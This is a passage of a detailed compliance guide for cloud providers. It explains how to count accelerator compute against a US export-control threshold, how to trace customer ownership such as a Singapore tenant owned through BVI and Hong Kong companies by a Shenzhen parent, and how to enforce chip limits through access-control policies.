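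The wording of BIS's explanation of the rule does little to settle whether the sum covers one customer or all of them. BIS refers in one place to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" and in others to significant volumes for "companies". The law firms differ in the same way. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural. Even the singular may not mean one customer, because legal drafters often use a singular noun to include the plural.

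| | Tokyo and Osaka linked | Tokyo and Osaka separate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all covered customers | 12,665,600: licence needed | 6,332,800 at each site: no licence needed |
| Sum for each customer | 6,332,800 for each tenant: no licence needed | 6,332,800 for each tenant: no licence needed |

The argument for counting each customer separately is based on the rule's purpose. BIS says it wants to restrict computing power at a level that can be used to train or run advanced models. Two unrelated companies with 400 chips each cannot train the model that one company could train with 800, unless they work together. A large cloud could also exceed a combined threshold by serving hundreds of small Chinese businesses, even if none of them were training a model.

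Other arguments favor a combined total across covered customers. BIS attaches the threshold to the data center and puts the duty on whoever runs it. It addresses its instruction to existing services to any data center providing a significant volume to "companies", in the plural, with the relevant headquarters. A combined total is also harder to evade, because a customer gains nothing by dividing its order among subsidiaries. Both firms describe the threshold as "aggregate", which could support this reading but could equally mean adding up one customer's chips.

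Even if BIS counts customers separately, a provider should add together all tenants with the same ultimate parent. Otherwise a group in Shenzhen could open five subsidiaries and rent 700 chips through each. If Tenant A and Tenant B turned out to have the same parent, the provider in Japan should expect to need a licence whichever way BIS counts customers, as long as its sites are linked.

Until BIS settles the question, providers should count all covered customers together. A provider that does this when it doesn't have to loses some business or applies for a licence it did not need, but one that wrongly counts them separately may make an unlicensed transfer. BIS could remove the doubt with one sentence in the final rule, and providers should ask for it in their comments.

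### What to count

The provider also has to decide what it means for a customer to have a chip.

Reserved chips should count even while they are idle, because the rule is about access and a tenant with 400 chips reserved can start using all of them at any time. If Tenants A and B typically keep 250 chips each busy, a count of chips in use gives 7,916,000 TPP and appears to leave plenty of room, even though both tenants could go to 400 at the same moment. BIS took a similar approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, under which any TPP approved in a licence would have counted against the host country's allocation. The comparison is only suggestive, because that rule no longer applies and dealt with shipments.

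Customers who rent on demand have no reservation, but their accounts normally limit how many chips they can start. That limit is the safest measure of the compute they have been given. If a provider gives every new account a generous default limit, its covered customers may together be able to start thousands of chips, even though most have never used more than a handful. The sensible response is to lower each customer's limit to what that customer needs.

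For the same reason, the peak is a better measure than the average. A customer that runs 1,600 H200s for six hours a day averages 400 over the day, the same number Tenant A wants, but for those six hours it has 25,331,200 TPP, more than twice the threshold. Monthly billing totals don't show such bursts, so the provider needs a record of how many chips each customer could use at any moment.

Adding tenants' allowances counts chips more than once if the tenants use the same chips at different times. If Tenant A may use a group of 400 chips only by day and Tenant B may use the same chips only by night, covered customers never have more than 400 chips between them at once. The provider can reasonably count the group once, provided its scheduler stops each tenant from starting early or running late.

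Some providers also split a single chip among tenants. Nvidia's partitioning feature can divide an H200 into up to seven isolated parts. The EAR define TPP for the whole chip and give no rule for parts of one, so a provider that wants to count only one-seventh of the chip's TPP toward a covered customer's total has no rule to support it. Where tenants take turns through software, a customer may briefly get the entire chip when the others are idle. Counting the whole chip is the cautious choice, and it will make little difference for most providers, since customers who want hundreds of accelerators rarely rent them in slices.

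A managed AI service doesn't assign chips to individual customers, but the provider can estimate how many a customer could use from its limit on simultaneous requests. If one copy of a model runs on eight H200s and answers 20 requests at a time, a customer with a limit of 1,000 simultaneous requests could occupy 50 copies, or 400 chips. It's unclear whether BIS would treat answering prompts as providing access to computing power, but BIS mentions running models as well as training them, so a provider should make this estimate for its largest customers.

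**Compute bought through a reseller.** Indirect access counts too. If a Dutch reseller rents 1,000 H200s in Tokyo and passes 300 of them on to a Chinese company, the provider should add those 300 to Tenant A's 400, for a total of 11,082,400 TPP. That leaves room for 57 more H200s at that site, before the provider adds anything in Osaka.

If the reseller will not say who uses the chips, the provider cannot reliably measure how many serve covered customers. A provider that has asked and received no answer has a warning sign on record, and it could reasonably count all 1,000 chips, which alone exceed the threshold, until the reseller produces a customer list. Treating every reseller's full capacity as Chinese would be excessive, however, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge.

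The provider may also share its building with competitors. If another cloud company in the same Tokyo building rents 400 chips to Chinese customers, the "data center" could exceed the threshold even though neither company does on its own, and neither is likely to know the other's customers. In its guidance for the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS asked the owner of the chips to apply for authorisation. Counting each owner's chips separately would also be workable here, but BIS should confirm this approach.

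### Setting a quota

Once the provider has a method of counting, it can set a quota for the total computing power available to covered customers. The quota should be lower than 12 million TPP because the records will sometimes be wrong or late. How much lower is a business decision. A 10% margin would set it at 10.8 million TPP, enough for 682 H200s, or 85 full servers with 680 chips. If Tenant A already has 400 chips and Tenant B wants 400, Tenant B can have 280. To supply the other 120, the provider would need a licence or a good reason to think that its sites are not linked.

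The provider should set the quota in TPP and convert it into chips only when it allocates them. If it replaces Tenant A's 400 H200s with 400 B200s, the number of chips stays the same, but Tenant A now has 14.4 million TPP and exceeds the threshold by itself on either reading of the rule.

No sensible margin is large enough to cover a customer that the provider has misclassified. A 10% margin is about 75 H200s, and Tenant A wants 400. While the provider believes that Tenant A is Singaporean, it records 400 chips as allocated to covered customers. When it learns about Tenant A's parent, that figure rises to 800. A provider should therefore count a new tenant's chips against the quota from the start, and stop only after establishing where the tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered.

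### What separating the sites would change

If the provider ran Tokyo and Osaka independently, each would have its own threshold. Tenants A and B could each have their 400 chips, leaving room for another 357 at each site before subtracting any safety margin. Across the two sites, covered customers could have 1,514 H200s without a licence under § 744.24.

To do this, the provider would have to stop sending jobs to whichever site was free and stop treating the two stores of data as one. This would make the provider somewhat less efficient and deprive customers of a convenient backup. The provider would also have to change its emergency plans. If Osaka lost power and Tenant B's work moved to Tokyo, Tokyo alone would supply 12,665,600 TPP, which would put the provider over the threshold on the combined reading.

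A less drastic option follows from Morrison Foerster's suggestion to separate covered customers' computing power from everyone else's. The provider could put Tenant A on an isolated cluster in Tokyo and Tenant B on another in Osaka, each with its own scheduler and storage, while its other customers kept using both sites. Moving both tenants onto one shared cluster of their own would not help, because the chips they use are the ones that count. Isolated clusters in separate cities would still be risky, because the definition refers to linked facilities, and BIS might decide that two buildings are linked if most of their customers use them as one.

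Customers can also undo the separation. A customer with 400 chips at each of two sites could connect them over its own network and train one model on all 800. A provider that relies on separate thresholds should forbid this in the contract and look for heavy, sustained traffic between the two clusters.

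## Checking a customer before access is granted

The provider left Tenant A's 400 chips out of the covered-customer total because it had recorded Tenant A as a Singapore company. Tenant A is registered in Singapore, has its office and staff there, and filled in the sign-up form truthfully, but nobody at the provider had checked who owned it.

In a fuller check, the provider first verifies the company's details and contacts, then traces its owners up to the ultimate parent and establishes where that parent is headquartered. It screens these names against lists of restricted parties and asks what the chips are for and whether the customer will resell them. It then decides whether to grant access and records the reason. BIS does not prescribe these steps, so providers have considerable choice in how they carry them out.

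The provider can open a customer's tenant for ordinary servers and storage on the first day, but keep the tenant's limit on restricted accelerators at zero until a reviewer approves more. The same limit should apply to free trials.

### What to collect

The most detailed official model for a sign-up check is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It grew out of a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers, who could rent an American server, attack from it and quickly move to another. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. An October 2023 order added concerns about foreigners training large AI models on rented machines.

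The text of the proposal is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies. Before opening an account for a foreign company, a provider would have had to obtain:

- its business name, and any other names it trades under;
- its principal place of business, the jurisdiction under whose laws it is organised, and the locations from which it will use the service;
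- the names of its beneficial owners;
- its means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number; and
- the IP addresses it uses to reach or administer the account, with dates and times.

A provider of restricted accelerators also needs to know where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and how the customer intends to use the chips. The proposal left both off its list of customer details because its main purpose was to help investigators find the people behind an attack.

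The proposal's exemption for Americans would also be a mistake here. It excused a customer from the checks if the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", which includes any company organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. A Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen company could have qualified if its only beneficial owner was a director living in California. Under § 744.24, the same subsidiary is a covered customer when it rents chips in Tokyo.

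In March 2025, AGORA still listed the proposal as not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, on which the proposal's reseller checks and reports on large training runs were based. He left the 2021 order in place, so the Commerce Department could still finish the part on customer identity. Providers don't have to follow the proposal, but they can adopt parts of it.

They should borrow selectively, because a file of passports and card numbers would attract thieves. ITIF, a think tank that supported the proposal's goal, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing this information would create new privacy risks for customers. For export control, a provider can avoid much of that risk, because most of the information it needs concerns companies and a good deal of it is public. It can leave card numbers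 with its payment processor and ask for personal identity documents only from the person who signs the contract and from individual owners it cannot identify in another way. The proposal would also have required providers to use encryption or other protections to keep these records from employees who did not need to know them.

When the Commerce Department first consulted on the idea in 2021, some respondents worried that it might conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with such obligations, in that the information was either not protected by the law or covered by an exemption. European regulators may not agree, so a provider with European customers should get its own legal advice before copying the list.

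### Verifying the company

A provider can rely on the customer's own declaration, ask for documents or consult an official company registry.

A declaration takes the customer a minute, costs the provider almost nothing, and puts the customer on record. If Tenant A signs a declaration that it has no parent in China, the provider can end the contract when it learns that this is false, and can show that it asked. But a front company will sign a false declaration, so a declaration is useful mainly as a claim for the provider to check.

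A company registry entry is better evidence than what the customer provides because it comes from an outside source. But many registries publish what companies file without checking it, and some do not publish shareholders at all. Documents such as a shareholder register or audited accounts can fill those gaps. Because the customer supplies them, the reviewer should confirm important ones with whoever issued them.

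It makes sense to require a declaration from every customer, check the registry for those that want restricted accelerators, and ask for documents when the registry lacks the necessary information. The 2024 proposal was similarly flexible and would have accepted documents, other methods or both, as long as the provider could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. It would also have required providers to decide in advance when to refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when to close an account after checks failed.

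The provider should also verify that the person signing up works for the company they name, because anyone can type the name of a respectable Singapore business into a form. A reviewer can call the company on a number from its website or registry filing and ask whether it ordered 400 accelerators.

Customer checks can be automatic or manual. Commercial identity services can match a company to registry data in seconds. They treat every applicant the same way and cost little per check, but they can trace ownership only as far as their databases go. A human reviewer can read an annual report in Chinese and ask the customer difficult questions, but manual review takes days, and two reviewers may reach different conclusions.

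Most providers will want to check small requests automatically and have a reviewer check large ones. But if a provider lets anyone rent one eight-chip server without a reviewer, 95 accounts can together rent 760 H200s, which is enough to pass the threshold. Even customers who are checked automatically should therefore declare their ultimate parent, and their chips should count against the covered-customer quota until the provider has verified the declaration.

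Respondents to the Commerce Department's 2021 consultation commonly complained that new requirements would be expensive. They also said that providers had no uniform set of sign-up data, though most collected an email address and a means of payment. The expense is easy to justify for customers like Tenant A, because a reviewer may need three days to trace the owners, while 400 accelerators bring in about $7 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

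The complaint is stronger for a small provider with hundreds of customers who each rent a few chips. But a provider with 757 or fewer H200s cannot exceed the § 744.24 threshold by itself, whoever its customers are. It still has to screen for restricted parties, which is much cheaper than tracing every owner. The 2024 proposal had two ideas worth keeping. It would have let providers adapt their checks to their size and risks, and it would have let a US company that only resold another provider's service adopt that provider's program by agreement.

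Some respondents objected more fundamentally that capable attackers would evade identity checks. Some attackers certainly would, but a customer that has to forge a shareholder register takes a greater risk than one that only has to leave its parent company off a form, and the forged document may later help an investigator.

### Tracing Tenant A to its parent

Tenant A gave the provider a Singapore street address, a company payment card from a Singapore bank and an IP address in Singapore. All three were genuine, so they would have passed an ordinary fraud check.

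The address shows where Tenant A works, and the IP address shows where its connection appeared to come from. The card shows that a bank accepted Tenant A as a customer. The bank may have examined its owners, but it was checking for money laundering and had no reason to refuse a card because of a Chinese parent company. A company in Shenzhen could imitate all of this with a rented office and a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another location. Tenant A didn't need to, because its engineers work in Singapore.

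Suppose the provider now gives the file to a reviewer. She starts with Singapore's company registry, which lists three shareholders. The two founders, both Singaporean, hold 20% each. A company in the British Virgin Islands holds the other 60%.

The registry in the British Virgin Islands doesn't publish the shareholders of such companies, so an automatic search would probably end there. The reviewer asks Tenant A for the holding company's shareholder register, certified by its registered agent, the local firm that every company there must appoint. She contacts the agent herself to confirm the certificate. The register lists one shareholder, a company in Hong Kong.

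Hong Kong's registry does publish shareholders, and she finds that a publicly traded company in Shenzhen owns all of the Hong Kong company. According to the Shenzhen company's annual report, its largest shareholder is an individual with 19%, and no other company controls it, so it is Tenant A's ultimate parent. The report also gives its headquarters as Shenzhen, which makes Tenant A a covered customer.

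She might have reached the same answer by searching for Tenant A's name in Chinese as well as English. Listed companies commonly name their main subsidiaries in their annual reports, so the search could have turned up the parent's report within minutes. This search is worth trying first, though finding nothing is only weak evidence that a customer has no listed parent.

Tenant A could also refuse to hand over the register. The reviewer would then know nothing about the owner of 60% of the company, and the provider would struggle to claim that it had done robust due diligence. The provider should keep counting Tenant A against the quota or decline to supply it with any restricted accelerators.

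**A 25% ownership threshold is not enough.** The 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. No individual owns 25% of Tenant A. The founders have 20% each, and the Shenzhen company's largest shareholder has an indirect stake of only 11.4% (19% of the company's 60% stake). The managing director, one of the Singaporean founders, would count under "substantial control". A provider might read that phrase broadly enough to include executives in Shenzhen, but it could also read it narrowly, follow the definition and record no connection with China.

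A 25% ownership test works well for finding one person behind a shell company, but badly when the owner is a large company with thousands of shareholders, as many Chinese technology companies are. A 10% threshold would identify the individual in this case, but the provider would have to collect many more people's details and could still miss a parent company with no large shareholder. For § 744.24, the reviewer should follow the chain of companies to the top and look at individuals only if the chain ends with them.

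### Headquarters, ownership and control

A headquarters test depends on where a company is run, which often differs from where it is incorporated. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. A provider that recorded only the jurisdiction of incorporation would classify one of China's largest cloud companies as a Cayman Islands company. The best evidence of where a company is run is usually an annual report or stock exchange filing, together with where the chief executive and other senior managers work.

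Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export controls, according to Morrison Foerster. Tenant A would therefore be a covered customer even if its chain of owners ended with the Hong Kong company.

The test can also clear a customer that looks suspicious. A company that has in fact moved its management to Singapore, and has no parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, is not a covered customer, even if its founders are Chinese citizens. But a company that has moved only its registered address, while its executives still run it from Beijing, has not really moved its headquarters. Reviewers who treat a Chinese surname as a warning sign will learn nothing about where a company is headquartered, will offend lawful customers, and may break discrimination laws.

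Ownership tests use percentages, and the most important one for providers is in the suspended rule on affiliates. Under that rule, Entity List restrictions automatically apply to any entity in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and corporate ownership, gives an example of how the stakes are counted. Listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C becomes restricted. If C owns 50% of company D, D becomes restricted too, even though A and B indirectly own only 25% of it (17.5% and 7.5%), because the rule applies separately at each level and counts C as a restricted owner.

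The rule applies only from parent to subsidiary, so a listed subsidiary does not make its unlisted parent restricted. It is also based on ownership rather than control, so a listed company that holds 40% of the shares and can appoint the whole board would not meet the 50% test. However, BIS regards a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for more checks.

The suspension runs through 10 January 2027, but that date may depend more on trade talks than on industry action. Kharon reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, signalled the latest extension in September and cited efforts to reach a broader deal with China. BIS left the public comments on the rule for a later rulemaking when it extended the suspension, so the terms could also change.

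Providers should collect ownership percentages while the suspension lasts. Under the rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign company has to find out how much. If it can't, it needs a licence before going ahead. Dealing with an unlisted company carries some risk even during the suspension. Kharon quotes BIS's guidance that this would likely break the rules if the company acted as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed one.

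Control is the hardest of the three to establish, because it can rest on contracts as well as shares. A Chinese investor with 40% of a Singapore company might have the right to choose its directors. Several Chinese internet companies use agreements with shareholders to run businesses whose shares they do not own. A lawyer would need to assess whether the investor in such a case is the "ultimate parent", and BIS could clarify this in the final rule. Until then, a provider should treat anyone who can appoint most of the board as a parent.

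The due diligence that BIS requires also covers stakes too small to meet the licence test. A Shenzhen fund's 5% stake in a Dutch start-up would not make the start-up a covered customer, but the provider should know about the stake and record why it concluded that the start-up's parent was elsewhere.

| Test | What the provider has to find out | Result for Tenant A |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Which individuals own at least 25% or have substantial control | A Singaporean managing director, and perhaps executives in Shenzhen |
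| Affiliates rule (suspended) | Whether listed parties together own at least 50% | Restricted only if the Shenzhen company is listed or meets the 50% test itself |
| § 744.24, licence requirement | Whether the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | Covered customer |
| § 744.24, due diligence | Whether anyone in those places owns or controls any part of it | Yes, 60% |

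### Screening the names

It makes sense for the reviewer to screen the customer's own name first, since a match may make the rest of the check unnecessary, and then each owner in the chain as she finds them. She can also screen the directors and the person signing the contract. The US government offers a free search tool that combines the Entity List with its other main export and sanctions lists.

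An exact name search is quick but easy to defeat, because one Chinese company may appear under several English spellings, with or without "Technology" or the name of its city. A looser search catches these variations but also returns many innocent companies. Reviewers can usually settle a possible match by comparing addresses and registration numbers. The provider should tell the customer what information is needed and let them reply, because otherwise a company may lose a contract for having a common name.

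Screening against the US blacklist would have been enough to identify some recent customers in Malaysia. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies, including Singapore-based Megaspeed. A search of an up-to-date list finds Megaspeed immediately, even though checking only whether a customer was in China would have missed it. But the list helps only after the US government has added a company, which may have been using the chips for months by then.

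### Asking about use and resale

A company can pass every ownership check and still be working for someone else. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. A provider with such a customer needs to ask who will benefit from the work as well as who owns the customer.

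The simplest way to ask customers how they will use the chips is a list of boxes to tick, such as training, inference or recommender system. The answers are easy to sort, but customers can easily make them up. For a large request, an engineer at the provider can learn much more from a half-hour conversation about the size of the model, where the data comes from and why the job needs 400 chips. A customer with a real project can generally explain it without revealing any code. A company with twelve employees that wants 400 H200s for a customer-service chatbot will have more trouble explaining why it needs so many.

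The provider should also ask who will have accounts, where those people work and which company employs them. The contract should record the answers and require the customer to report changes, so that the provider can later compare the customer's activity with what the customer said.

If the customer plans to resell access, the provider has three main options. It can forbid resale, which is the simplest to administer but rules out a large part of the cloud business. It can approve each of the reseller's customers itself. Or it can let the reseller do the checks, under the provider's supervision.

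The 2024 proposal took the last approach. It would have required US providers to make sure that every foreign reseller kept a written identification program with the same checks on foreign customers, and to give the Commerce Department a copy within ten calendar days of a request. A provider with evidence that a reseller was failing to run its program would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problems, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days.

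Those terms would be a good start for a contract, but a promise to run checks is not enough for the provider to calculate its own covered-customer total. For that, the provider needs to know each end customer's ultimate parent and the most chips that customer can use. The reseller also has to collect this information from any customer that resells in turn.

Resellers may reasonably fear that a provider with their customer list will try to win those customers. The provider can restrict the names to its compliance staff and keep them from the sales team, or it can accept an independent auditor's report of how many chips go to covered customers. An auditor costs more, and the provider still needs enough detail to screen for restricted parties. But if a reseller rejects every such arrangement, the provider would have to rely on the reseller's word and take a serious legal risk.

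### BIS's warning signs

On 13 May 2025, BIS published guidance to help companies keep advanced chips from being diverted, alongside its policy statement on training AI models. It advised sellers to take several steps with new customers, especially those outside a group of close US allies:

- check when the customer was incorporated, and look harder at companies formed after October 2022, when the chip controls began;
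- find out whether any parent company is in a D:5 country or Macau;
- ask about the end use and the end users; and
- assess whether the data center that will receive the chips has the infrastructure to run them.

The guidance lists similar red flags, including a customer that had never received advanced chips before the controls began, a customer that withholds information about its end users, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling for the equipment it has ordered.

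BIS wrote this mainly for companies that sell hardware, so a cloud provider's supplier should ask about the provider's buildings, owners and customers. The provider can then ask its own customers the same questions about ownership and use. The question about power and cooling matters less for them, since the provider owns the servers.

The EAR also has an older list of red flags for every kind of export, and several apply well to the cloud. These include an order that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer with little business background, and a customer that turns down routine installation and training. A cloud provider might see these signs in a new company that reserves hundreds of accelerators for a year, pays in advance from another company's account and declines any help in setting them up.

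A recent incorporation date is, on its own, a weak sign that a customer is a front company. Many ordinary AI start-ups were founded after October 2022 because investment in the field surged in the years that followed. A provider that refused them all would lose much of its market and catch few front companies. Tenant A's founding in 2023 is therefore little reason for suspicion by itself. A much stronger sign is a young company placing a very large order while its majority shareholder is in a jurisdiction that conceals company ownership.

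A red flag obliges the provider to ask further questions. If the customer gives a satisfactory answer that the reviewer can check, the sale can go ahead. If the reviewer ignores the flag, BIS may later treat that as evidence that the provider knew about the problem.

### Making the decision

The provider may still be able to serve Tenant A after the reviewer finds a Chinese parent. The finding means that Tenant A's 400 H200s count toward the § 744.24 threshold, but they use up only a little over half of it. The provider can therefore serve Tenant A without a licence as long as its other covered customers leave enough room and no other restriction applies. If Tenant B has already used most of the threshold, the provider can offer Tenant A fewer chips, put it on a waiting list or apply for a licence.

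This partly answers the complaint that such checks punish lawful customers. The Commerce Department received 522 comments on the 2024 proposal, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some commenters warned that honest AI developers would move to non-US providers to avoid being identified. Under § 744.24 they would gain little by moving, since foreign operators of the same chips have the same duty. Delay can still harm lawful customers, and a start-up that waits six weeks for an answer may miss its chance to launch. A provider can reduce the harm by publishing a list of the documents it needs, setting itself a deadline for a decision and letting rejected customers correct mistakes.

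Software can approve a small request when the registry, declaration and list searches all agree. A person who earns no commission on the sale should decide on any request that is large or has inconsistent results. For an order the size of Tenant A's, a second reviewer adds little expense and makes it harder for one employee to approve a friend's request improperly.

The reviewer then records her decision and the reasons for it, in enough detail for a colleague to understand them a year later. The entry for Tenant A would name each company in the ownership chain, with its percentage and the document that proved it. It would also state that the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, that the provider is treating Tenant A as a covered customer, and that the tenant's limit is 400 H200s. The 2024 proposal would also have required the provider to note how it resolved any substantive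 discrepancy, such as a shareholder who appears in the registry but not on the customer's form.

The entry needs a date and time because the licence requirement depends on what the provider knew when the transaction took place. A review completed on Thursday is poor evidence of care if Tenant A started its first job the Monday before.

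## Tying the verified customer to accounts, roles and workloads

The reviewer's entry for Tenant A is in a compliance file, which the scheduler that allocates chips doesn't read. The provider has to turn the entry into settings that its identity and access management (IAM) system checks whenever Tenant A requests a restricted accelerator. Otherwise, enforcing the limit of 400 H200s depends on the provider's engineers remembering it.

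BIS leaves the method to providers, but two public documents help. *Requirements for AI Clouds* (NVIDIA, 2026) lists what NVIDIA expects of the cloud companies it rents computing capacity from, and NVIDIA also offers it to the rest of the industry as a reference. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls written for US federal agencies, and many companies also follow it. Neither document is about export control, so a provider has to adapt them.

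### Creating the tenant

When the provider creates a tenant, it should attach a few facts to it, known as attributes. For Tenant A these would be:

- customer status: covered;
- ultimate parent: the Shenzhen company, with its registration number;
- site: Tokyo;
- limit: 6,332,800 TPP, or 400 H200s; and
- next review due: 1 June 2027.

Customer status needs four values: unverified, covered, not covered, and barred (for Part 744 parties). Every new tenant starts as unverified, with a limit of zero. The parent company's registration number lets the provider find other tenants with the same parent, even if they spell its name differently.

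The customer must not be able to edit these attributes. Clouds commonly let customers put their own labels on servers and storage, and NVIDIA requires this feature. If customer status were one of these labels, Tenant A's administrator could change "covered" to "not covered". The provider should keep the status in its own register, where only its compliance staff can change it. It can let customers see their status so they can challenge mistakes.

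The rule that checks the status needs the same protection. NVIDIA requires clouds to support organisation-level "guardrail" policies, which apply to everything below that level and can't be weakened from there. The cloud must block and log any attempt to create or change a resource in violation of these policies. However, "organisation" in NVIDIA's specification appears to mean the top level of the customer's own tenancy. A guardrail there would stop Tenant A's junior engineers but perhaps not its chief administrator. An export rule has to be set one level above the tenancy, where nobody at the customer can change it.

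Some providers may not have guardrails, because the earlier list of eight identity requirements in NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* doesn't include them. A provider that built its cloud to that list should check whether it has them.

### Connecting the customer's sign-in system

Most large customers already have a directory of their employees and don't want a separate set of passwords for each cloud. They can use federation, in which the provider relies on the customer's own sign-in system. When one of Tenant A's engineers opens the provider's website, the site sends her to Tenant A's sign-in page. Tenant A's system checks her credentials and sends back a signed token with her name and the groups she belongs to. The provider confirms that the signature is genuine and that the token came from Tenant A's system, was meant for this provider and hasn't expired.

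NVIDIA requires clouds to support federation and make these checks. It also requires them to let administrators turn off local passwords for ordinary users. Without that setting, an engineer who has left Tenant A might still log in with an old local password that the directory has no record of.

With federation, the customer decides who its users are. If Tenant A adds another company's staff to its directory, the provider will accept their tokens too. This is a bigger problem with a Dutch customer whose chips do not count toward the threshold than with Tenant A, whose chips already do.

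When setting up the connection, the provider can reduce the risk by finding out who runs the sign-in system. If a supposedly independent Dutch company uses the directory of a Shenzhen group, the reviewer should check its ownership again. The provider should also require its own approval for any email domain that a customer adds later. NVIDIA wants clouds to route several domains to one sign-in system, which is convenient for a company with two brands but could also let in a second company.

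The next decision is how users must prove who they are. NVIDIA requires multifactor authentication for administrative interfaces but does not require it to be phishing-resistant. A six-digit phone code would qualify, even though a fake sign-in page can collect the code and immediately use it on the real site. A security key prevents this by signing a message tied to the address of the site that requested it, so a response collected by a fake site does not work on the real one.

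A provider of restricted accelerators should require phishing-resistant sign-in from anyone who can start jobs or add users. Otherwise, an intruder who stole an account at the Dutch company could train a model on the provider's chips, and the provider's count of covered customers' computing power would be wrong even though the Dutch company was honest.

With federation, the customer's system signs users in, so the provider should accept only tokens marked as coming from a phishing-resistant sign-in. The provider still has to trust the customer to mark them accurately. For the few people who administer a tenant, it can add a second check that uses a security key registered directly with the provider. These controls don't stop a customer from willingly lending its accounts, so the provider has to look for that after access begins.

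### Roles for people, attributes for companies

In role-based access control, a user's permissions depend on their job function. Tenant A might have an administrator who manages users, job runners who can start work on accelerators, data managers who look after storage, and an auditor who can only read logs. NVIDIA requires clouds to let customers assign these roles to groups, so a new engineer gets the right permissions by joining the right group. Roles also make permissions easy to check, because the provider can see who may start jobs by listing the job runners.

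Roles work badly for export control because whether a customer is covered depends on the company, not on the job of the person signing in. To make roles reflect this, the provider would need one job-runner role for covered customers, another for unverified customers and another for everyone else. Four jobs, three statuses and two sites make 24 roles, and separate roles for H200s and B200s would make 48. If a reviewer found that a customer had a parent company in Shenzhen, the provider would have to move all of that customer's users to new roles, and any account it missed would keep its old permissions.

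Attribute-based access control avoids this by checking facts about the user, the tenant and the chips when a request arrives. When the provider changes one value, the customer's status, the change applies to every user's next request. But a wrong value also affects every user at once. The provider also has more difficulty predicting who will be able to use a group of chips, because access depends on the values at the time. The provider can catch some errors by running test requests through the policy before each change.

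It makes sense to use roles to control what each person may do inside a tenant and attributes to control what the tenant may have.

### A policy for Tenant A

The provider needs one rule for setting limits and another for starting jobs.

The first rule applies when the provider's staff set or raise a tenant's limit. If Tokyo and Osaka are linked, the combined limits of all covered and unverified tenants must not exceed the quota of 10.8 million TPP. An employee who tries to give Tenant B a limit of 400 H200s on top of Tenant A's 400 therefore gets an error message.

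The second rule applies when anyone asks for chips. The cloud refuses every request for restricted accelerators unless a policy allows it, and Tenant A's policy could be as short as this:

```
WHEN a principal requests restricted accelerators for Tenant A:

    REFUSE if the principal's home tenant is not Tenant A
    REFUSE if the principal does not have the job-runner role
    REFUSE if Tenant A's status is missing or barred
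    REFUSE if Tenant A's review date has passed
    REFUSE if the chips are not in Tokyo
    REFUSE if TPP in use + TPP requested > 6,332,800

    OTHERWISE ALLOW, and add the request to TPP in use
```

Suppose Tenant A is using 320 H200s, or 5,066,240 TPP, and one of its engineers, who is a job runner, requests another 64 in Tokyo. Tenant A's covered status still allows it to use chips within its limit, and its review isn't due until June. The 64 chips would bring its total to 6,079,488 TPP, an increase of 1,013,248. That is within the limit, so the system allows the request.

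An hour later a colleague asks for one server with eight B200s. He also passes the first five checks. The server would bring Tenant A to 392 chips, which is fewer than 400. But each B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the server would add 288,000 TPP and bring the total to 6,367,488. That is above the limit, so the system rejects the request.

The last line of the policy has to run in the same step as the check before it. Suppose two engineers each ask for 16 H200s at the same moment, when Tenant A already has 384. If the system checks both requests before recording either, each request will appear to bring the total to 400, but Tenant A will end up with 416. The provider has to use one of the standard database methods for preventing this.

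The final check belongs next to the scheduler, where every request has to pass, whether it comes from the website, a script, a reservation or a managed service that starts servers on the customer's behalf. In Guo and Tomlinson's plan, the scheduler runs in the management zone, while an "access zone" checks users and administrators who connect from outside. A check in the access zone alone would miss requests for more chips from jobs that are already running.

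If the register of tenants is unavailable, the safest response is to refuse new requests and let existing jobs continue. Refusals will annoy customers, so the register needs to be at least as reliable as the scheduler. A broken link between Tokyo and Osaka is less serious because the provider has already divided the quota into limits for each tenant and site. Tokyo can keep serving Tenant A without data from Osaka on Tenant B's usage.

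### Service accounts, jobs and AI agents

Software starts some of the jobs in a data center. A customer may have a script that retrains a model every night, and the training job has to read data and save results. The script and the job should each have their own principal, because if a program runs under an engineer's account, no one can tell from the logs which actions were the engineer's.

A service account is an account for a program. NVIDIA requires clouds to record an owner for each one and help customers find unused ones. It also allows long-lived credentials such as API keys, which are strings that a program sends to prove its identity, as long as the cloud can make them expire and replace them regularly. An API key has no second factor, so anyone who gets a copy can use it from anywhere. A provider could reasonably accept such keys for ordinary storage but refuse them for starting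 jobs on restricted accelerators.

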